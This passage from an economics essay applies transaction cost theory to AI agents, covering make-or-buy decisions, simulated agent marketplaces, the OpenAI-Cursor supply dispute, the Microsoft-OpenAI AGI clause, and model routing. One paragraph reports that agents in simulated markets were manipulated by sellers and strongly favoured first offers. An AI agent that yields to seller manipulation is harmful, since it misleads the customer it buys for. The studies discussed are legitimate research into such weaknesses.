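| Cheap to check | Separate service, such as extracting data from standard invoices | Control stays together: a lawyer answers for a filed brief even if every citation is right |
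| Expensive to check | Control stays together, unless a warranty or certificate reassures the customer | Control stays together, as with an audit conclusion |

This claim is narrower than saying that whole products will stay in one piece. An auditor can still send calculations to an outside model, provided the auditor keeps the evidence, the review and the decision. Agents make record-keeping harder because the same request can lead to different steps on different days, so a reviewer needs a record of what the agent did as well as its answer.

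Rules and guidance can also make customers and regulators comfortable with automation in work that once needed a person throughout. For example, companies now offer automated investment management under the rules for registered advisers, and staff at the US securities regulator have explained what those rules require of these companies.

Assembling parts through an agent has a cost that Hydari and Muzaffar call rule debt, which may not appear for years. Suppose the furniture maker's staff tell the agent in various prompts to send any purchase above a certain amount to the accountant. When the amount changes, somebody has to find every prompt that mentions it. A tax product would probably have kept the rule in one place, with a record of who changed it.

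Open protocols don't protect the specialists much either. A protocol specifies how an agent calls a tool, but the agent's owner decides which tool it calls first. The owner can also build a competing tool, or learn from customers' requests which tools to build. OpenAI once let other companies offer plugins inside ChatGPT and later ended the program. A specialist that tailors its product to one agent is in the same position as the metalworking shop that built a tool for one customer. Hydari and Muzaffar use Williamson's hold-up argument to advise against such tailoring.

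Both papers rely on argument and on cases chosen to illustrate it, and neither has data on what companies have done. Their prediction still resembles Masten's result for aerospace parts, where the company itself mostly made the parts that were both specialised and complex. It also takes in responsibility, which the older theory mostly left out and which can keep work in one place even when the supplier is honest and nobody has invested in anything specific to the relationship.

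### Agents trading in simulated markets

Researchers can more easily test whether agents are good buyers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulates a market in which some AI agents act for customers and others act for businesses such as Mexican restaurants and contractors. Many agents search, exchange messages and make deals at the same time, whereas most earlier tests involved one agent doing a task or two agents negotiating.

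In the experiments in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents running on the best models came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers, but only when search worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, so a quick reply gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer.

Suppose three equally good offers arrive in turn and the agent is ten times as likely to take the first as either of the others. The first supplier wins 10 times out of 12, or 83% of the time. If the agent is thirty times as likely to take the first, that supplier wins 94% of the time. Suppliers would then do better to spend money on answering faster than on improving their work. A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by collecting all the offers and shuffling them before the agent reads them. But if three offers are worth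 100, 80 and 60 to the customer and the agent still takes whichever it reads first, the customer gets 80 on average, the same as from a random pick, and loses most of the benefit of easier searching.

Some agents in *Magentic Marketplace* (October 2025) were also vulnerable to manipulation by sellers. Newer models may do better, but if a company has to check its agent's purchases, the checking brings back a transaction cost. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tested agents in negotiations, found that current models resisted obvious attempts to exploit a contract. It did not study attackers who adapt to the agent's defences, as anyone trying to cheat a real buyer would.

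Rothschild complains that researchers too often compare agents with a perfect decision-maker, when the alternative is a person who also makes mistakes. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by using the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and anyone can accept. In these auctions, groups of people usually trade close to the price that economic theory predicts, as Vernon Smith showed in 1962.

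Suppose three buyers value an item at 100, 80 and 60, and three sellers have costs of 30, 50 and 70. At any price between 60 and 70, the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, for a total gain of 100. If the 60 buyer instead trades with the 30 seller, the 80 buyer with the 50 seller and the 100 buyer with the 70 seller, each pair gains 30, for a total of only 90. Auctions among people tend to prevent this. Markets of language-model agents ended up further from the predicted result than markets of people did, and the agents' behaviour varied widely between model families and between buyers and sellers.

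*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested AI agents in markets where sellers knew things that buyers didn't, and compared them with people from a similar experiment published in 2011. Among people, sellers with any customers averaged about 1.6 each. Among agents, they averaged between 2.5 and 4, depending on the version of the experiment, and a smaller share of sellers made any sales. The customers' agents may have chosen the same sellers because they ran on the same model and judged the offers in the same way. If that happened in a real market, cheaper buying could concentrate sales in a few companies even if every small supplier were equally easy to reach.

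*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) gives reason for caution about all such experiments. In its case study, rules meant to protect customers seemed to work very well, but the result depended heavily on the surrounding software and changed when the researchers generated the agents' behaviour again. Giving the sellers a stronger incentive to make money didn't consistently raise their profits, so the simulated sellers weren't responding to profit as real ones would. With sellers that followed a fixed script, the rules created value only when the sellers' tactics had been destroying it. Otherwise the rules might only shift the benefit between customers and sellers, or reduce the total. Simulations may therefore be better at finding agents' mistakes than at predicting prices or profits.

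### Which cost falls more

The abilities that would make agents excellent buyers would also help managers, as Klein and Wieczorek concede. An agent that can compare ten suppliers can also compare ten departments, and one that can monitor a contractor can also monitor a division. In Williamson's 1967 account, large firms lose information at each layer of management, so AI that passes reports up and down accurately should allow firms to grow.

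They think the answer depends on how quickly knowledge in a field goes out of date. Where knowledge is stable, as in routine logistics, they expect larger firms. In law, medicine or software they expect smaller ones, mainly because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. If following changes in tax law costs 50,000 a year, a specialist with 200 clients spends 250 per client, while a company that does it alone pays the full amount. This is a good reason to buy the knowledge but a weaker one to buy the whole service, since the company could subscribe to an updated set of rules and have its own agent apply them.

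The effect of a saving depends heavily on where it falls. In the invented example from the section on Coase and Williamson, arranging a transaction costs 2 + 6k on the market, 5 + 3k under a long-term contract with safeguards (a hybrid) and 11 + k inside a firm, where k measures how specialised the transaction is.

| What AI changes | Market is cheapest | Hybrid is cheapest | Firm is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
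| Nothing | k below 1 | k from 1 to 3 | k above 3 |
| Halves the cost of using the market | k below 5 | Never | k above 5 |
| Halves the cost of organising inside a firm | k below 0.64 | Never | k above 0.64 |
| Halves all three | k below 1 | k from 1 to 3 | k above 3 |
| Removes only the market's starting cost of 2 | k below 1.67 | k from 1.67 to 3 | k above 3 |

Halving every cost saves money but changes no decisions. The last row is probably closest to what agents can do now. Finding suppliers, comparing quotes and placing orders cost about the same for a screw as for a custom joint, and agents reduce these costs first. Companies would then move some purchases from long-term contracts to the open market, but they would keep making the same things themselves.

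## How AI companies have drawn the line between making and buying

AI companies must decide what to make and what to buy, and since 2025 several have publicly changed their decisions. Their contracts and purchases allow a rough check on the theory, although most of the information comes from the companies themselves, which seldom publish the terms.

### A supplier that stopped trusting its customer

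Cursor is a code editor in which AI models write and change programs. It has its own models but also buys others from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, so users can choose between them. In 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI in February, bought Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was a strong coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The companies tentatively agreed to merge in late April, and in June SpaceX said they had been training a model together for several months. The purchase closed on 14 August.

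Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed cut-off on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. Cursor would keep existing models until the cut-off but get no new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation.

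OpenAI's worry is closer to Teece's point about know-how than to hold-up. A model's know-how leaks through its output, so a customer that belongs to a competitor can do more damage than an independent one. OpenAI and Cursor couldn't have listed in advance everything a future owner of Cursor might do, so their contract gave OpenAI a way out.

SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor months before OpenAI gave notice, so this dispute can't have caused the purchase. Cursor may have worried about its suppliers earlier and wanted an owner with its own models, but nothing the companies published shows that. SpaceX gave competition as its reason, and it may also have wanted data from Cursor's users on how programmers work.

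### How much Cursor depended on OpenAI

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He also complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He had every reason to make the loss of access sound small, and the 5% figure is ambiguous. Hardly any users would leave over the cut-off if each sent one request in twenty to OpenAI, but Cursor could lose 5% of its customers if one user in twenty used only OpenAI's models.

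Switching was fairly easy for many users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists three choices. A developer could pay OpenAI directly and enter the account key in Cursor, install OpenAI's own coding agent as an extension inside the editor, or use another company's model. The key worked for chat and agent requests, but not for autocomplete, background agents or automatic model selection. The engineering that tied a model into those features was therefore much more specific to the relationship than the model itself.

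Little at stake was hard to replace, so Williamson's theory predicts that the parties will keep trading under a contract or part without much harm. They kept trading. OpenAI extended access when 12 November came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their output, and OpenAI said technical progress by both teams had made it possible. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms and that Grok Build will keep offering other suppliers' models.

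This appears to be one of Williamson's hybrids. But outsiders don't know what the protections are, so they can't tell whether the protections resolve OpenAI's complaint or only allowed the company to back down.

OpenAI may also have had a competitive motive, since it sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cursor. The analyst firm IDC interpreted the August decision as turning access to models into a competitive weapon in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). OpenAI's willingness to let developers use its models inside Cursor with their own keys slightly supports that interpretation, because its output would still have passed through an editor that SpaceX owned. However, those developers would have been bound by OpenAI's ordinary terms, and OpenAI could have cut them off one at a time.

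The December reversal is harder to explain as an attempt to weaken a rival, unless the attempt had become too expensive. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing power, as it already does to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month. None of this is confirmed. If the Anthropic figure is right, though, Anthropic rents computers from a company that makes competing models and also sells Anthropic's models in its editor. Rivalry alone evidently doesn't stop these companies from buying from one another.

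Anthropic had made a similar decision a year earlier. In June 2025 it cut most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, another code editor, with a few days' notice. Press reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought what was left.

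Windsurf lost its supply because of an expected acquisition that never happened. In both cases a change of ownership, or the prospect of one, disturbed a supply relationship that had worked. The field studies mostly examined the reverse, in which trouble with a supplier leads to a merger. We can't generalise much from two code editors that became news because they were popular and their suppliers sold competing products. A furniture maker that rents a model to read its invoices gives OpenAI or Anthropic no such reason to cut it off.

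### The clause nobody could define

Microsoft and OpenAI began their partnership in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI needed money for computers and agreed to license some of its technology, but only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would end. Both companies therefore had a lot at stake in what counted as AGI, but there was no agreed test for it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened to the clause.

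| When | How the companies dealt with AGI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft licenses "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | AGI arrives when OpenAI has systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI, and an independent panel of experts has to verify it |
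| February 2026 | The companies say that the definition and process are unchanged |
| April 2026 | Payments no longer depend on the progress of the technology |

The charter's description would be very hard for a court to apply, because people disagree about what counts as valuable work and how to compare a machine with a person. The profit test, as reported, was also open to dispute, because it depended on what the systems were able to earn, which is a matter of opinion until they have earned it. The panel settled who would decide, much as a long-term coal contract may name an arbitrator, but it didn't improve the definition.

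The clause also let OpenAI, which stood to gain, start the process. Under the October 2025 terms (OpenAI, 2025), a verified declaration would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and the requirement to sell developers access to its models through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenAI would have known more than anyone else about how capable its systems were, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to dispute its claims. This is a clear example of the gaps that Williamson and Hart write about.

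The companies also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. In October 2025 they extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032 and included models built after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI (2026) says that under the April 2026 terms its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

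An invented example shows why both sides might prefer a fixed total. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft 10 a year for five years, but the payments end once the panel verifies AGI, and each year there is a 10% chance that this happens before the payment is due. Microsoft can expect 9 in the first year, 8.1 in the second and so on, for a total of about 37 instead of 50. A fixed total of 37 is worth the same on average, and neither side gains by arguing about what AGI is. The companies haven't published the cap, so it isn't known how the real deal compares. In exchange for certainty, OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early if its systems improved quickly.

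### Loosening where the theory expects tightening

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April change as at least the third since the start of 2025. Transaction cost theory predicts frequent renegotiation when a contract covers something nobody can foresee. It also predicts haggling over each change, and there was some here. When OpenAI agreed to use Amazon's chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, Microsoft talked of disputing the deal but never went to court, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The new contract then let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company. Companies in a hybrid arrangement typically settle disputes privately like this.

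But Williamson's theory also predicts that a purchase this complicated, with large investments on both sides, will tend to move inside one firm. Microsoft and OpenAI have instead loosened their ties. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right to match other offers to supply OpenAI's computing, and the same agreement allowed it to pursue AGI by itself or with others. It lost its exclusive licence in April 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that by July Microsoft was using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features in its apps.

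One explanation is that the investments were less specific than they look. OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which seems to be an extreme case of capacity built for one customer. But when many companies are short of computing power, Microsoft can probably rent a data centre that OpenAI doesn't want to somebody else. On this view, the quasi-rent was small, so the two companies could loosen their ties without much risk, and their decision is consistent with the theory.

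This explanation comes after the fact, and the same facts fit other explanations. Competition regulators would probably have resisted a full merger, and a nonprofit foundation had a say in OpenAI's future. Microsoft also had a stake of roughly 27%, so it would share in OpenAI's profits even where the contract favoured OpenAI. The stake works as a safeguard, but Microsoft might have wanted the investment anyway. That the two companies did not merge is therefore weak evidence that contracts were cheaper.

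Microsoft's case shows that a company can both make and buy what it needs. It has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 and also builds its own. A company with a usable second source can bargain better with the first, even if it rarely uses the second. The furniture maker could gain the same bargaining power by learning to make a plain version of its metal joint while still buying most of its joints.

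### Special models, general models and a model that chooses

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced separate models for writing code, finding security flaws, editing images, transcribing speech and holding spoken conversations. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports Microsoft's claim that the coding model, MAI Code 2, gives 98% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the cost. Microsoft also said its security model beat Astra on one security test at under 2% of the cost per task.

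Microsoft picked the tests, and promotional discounts may account for some of the price difference. Even if the figures are accurate, the better buy depends on the cost of fixing failures. Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol solves 80 of 100 programming tasks at a dollar each, and "98% of the performance" means that MAI Code 2 solves 78.4 of them on average at 40 cents each. MAI Code 2 saves 60 dollars but leaves 1.6 more tasks unsolved, so it is the better buy only if fixing each failure costs less than 37.50 dollars. If a programmer who earns 80 dollars an hour needs half an hour per failure, the general model, GPT-6.1 Sol, is still slightly the better buy. Specialized models are therefore most likely to be worth buying for large volumes of work where mistakes are cheap to fix.

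Specialised models also give up breadth. One tuned for everyday coding will be worse at advanced mathematics or science, and Microsoft says it is working on a general frontier model too. It may be selling specialised models because a company that is behind in general models can still compete on price in a few large markets, which has little to do with the division of labour.

OpenAI's coding models changed in the opposite direction. Its 2021 Codex was a separate model trained to write programs. OpenAI withdrew it in 2023 and sent developers to its general models. In 2025 it released coding versions of GPT-5, also under the Codex name, but the Codex it recommended to Cursor's users in 2026 was a coding agent. By then the name covered the software around a model as well as the model's weights. This fits the evidence that general models have been catching up with specialised ones, and it means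 that specialisation can move from the weights to the tools and instructions.

When a company can use several models, it needs a way to choose one for each request. *Frontalangriff auf OpenAI und Anthropic* (Gerke, 2026) describes Microsoft-Decision-1.1, a model that selects a suitable language model, prioritizes tasks and classifies data. This is meant to ensure that the company pays for an expensive model only when a request needs one.

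Routing easy requests to a smaller model can save a lot of money. Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests are easy, a large model costs 1 per request, a small one costs 0.05, and the router costs 0.01 per request. Sending everything to the large model costs 1,000. If the router sends all the easy requests and, by mistake, 10 of the 200 hard ones to the small model, the total is about 240. Routing still saves money unless each mistake costs more than about 76 to fix.

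Routing depends on recognising a hard request before doing the work. In the tax example, the invoice for the saw looks like any other invoice. A router would very likely send it to the cheap document reader, because the difficulty was in an email that nothing would prompt the router to link to the invoice. Routing works best for tasks whose difficulty is visible in the request itself.

A router makes many models look like one agent to the customer. The models have separate weights but one interface, and they may or may not share context. The router also hides the choice of supplier. A company that runs the router and sells some of the models has a reason to favour its own, which is the danger Hydari and Muzaffar saw in general agents that decide which specialist to call. A customer that can't see which model answered can't easily tell whether the router chose a cheap model because it was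 good enough or because it was more profitable.

Unlike OpenAI in its arrangement with Cursor, Microsoft will license the weights of its models to customers who want to adapt them to their own business. A customer that has the weights, and a licence that the supplier can't easily cancel, is much less exposed to a cut-off or a price rise. It still depends on the supplier for the next version. Even with the weights, Cursor would have lost access to OpenAI's future models, which OpenAI withheld from the day it gave notice.

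### What customers build and what they buy

Early in 2026 many investors decided that companies would soon write their own software instead of paying for subscriptions, because agents could now write, test and repair whole programs. An index of American software shares fell by about a quarter in the first three months of the year. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, uses Williamson's theory to examine the investors' prediction and finds it overstated for most kinds of business software.

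His first objection is that running, maintaining and changing a program takes 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost, by a common rule of thumb. Suppose a program costs 30 to build and 70 to run, while a packaged product costs 85, so the company buys the product. Agents then cut the building cost to 10 and the running cost to 56, but add 8 for model use and for checking their code. The total is now 74, which makes building cheaper than buying. But the total has fallen by only 26%, while the building cost has fallen by two thirds, and the seller can use the same agents to cut its own costs. If it lowered its price to 70, the company would go back to buying. Klotz expects sellers to spend most of their savings on new features instead, which would make building the cheaper choice more often than if they cut prices.

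He then sorts business software into four types. The last column below is what Williamson's theory would predict from specificity and complexity alone.

| Type of software | Example | Klotz's advice | Williamson's theory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and standard | Reporting dashboard | Build | Buy |
| Particular to the company, lightly regulated | Customer-facing feature | Build | Build |
| Standard but heavily regulated | Personnel system in a regulated industry | Buy | Buy |
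| Complex, fairly particular and regulated | Core banking system | Buy | Build |

The first and last rows reverse Masten's aerospace result, in which the company mostly bought simple standard parts and made complex specialised ones. Klotz doesn't mention the contrast, but his reasons explain it. Agents have made dashboards so cheap to produce that finding and paying a supplier may cost more than doing the work, which is Coase's argument applied to a very small job. The supplier of a banking system has spent years getting certified and learning the rules, which the buyer couldn't reproduce at any reasonable cost. Both reasons depend on production costs and know-how, which Langlois and Foss had accused Williamson of holding constant.

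Responsibility also affects the choice between making and buying. Companies that sell coding agents disclaim liability for the code, so a company that uses one to build its own payroll program has no one else to hold responsible if the program breaks the law. Hydari and Muzaffar reached a similar conclusion from the seller's perspective.

Klotz argues that building with AI is no longer fully in-house. The company owns the program but rents the models that write and maintain it. It pays by the token, so the cost of every change depends on the supplier's prices. The supplier may see the company's source code and business rules, the same request can produce different code on different days, and the tools change every few months. He therefore classes building with AI as a hybrid of making and buying. He thinks the company depends less on its supplier than it would with a packaged product, because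 it keeps the code and several suppliers offer comparable models. Companies can also run open models on their own machines, with some loss of quality.

The Cursor case supports Klotz's claim that models are easy to replace, since most of its traffic already went to other models. But if he is right, "hybrid" is a doubtful label, because renting a model is then an ordinary market purchase, just as a furniture maker that buys electricity is still making its own chairs. The label would fit only where a company has tied its work closely to one supplier's tools. Klotz's better argument for it is that a model takes in information about the business that an electricity company would never receive. He accepts that people may eventually regard the arrangement as ordinary in-house work, as they did with rented cloud computers.

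Programs also differ in how long their owners depend on a supplier. The owner of the model-written tax calculator needs one only when the forms change, while the owner of a customer-service program that calls a model for every answer needs one all day.

Klotz says he has not tested these arguments, and the figures he cites measure other things. One study of more than 129,000 public software projects found that between 16% and 23% had adopted coding agents within months of the agents' release, but a project can use an agent without replacing anything it used to buy. The fall in share prices reflects what investors expected customers to do. A review of 191 articles on outsourced computing, all written before agents, found that specificity, strategic importance and uncertainty predicted which work companies kept in-house, and that companies outsourcing mainly to save money were less satisfied.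 To find out whether agents have changed what companies make and what they buy, a researcher would need a list of the programs companies use and a record of which ones they wrote, followed over several years. Monteverde and Teece had similar data for car parts, though not over time. Klotz thinks it is too early for such a study because few companies yet have the cost records or settled habits it would measure.
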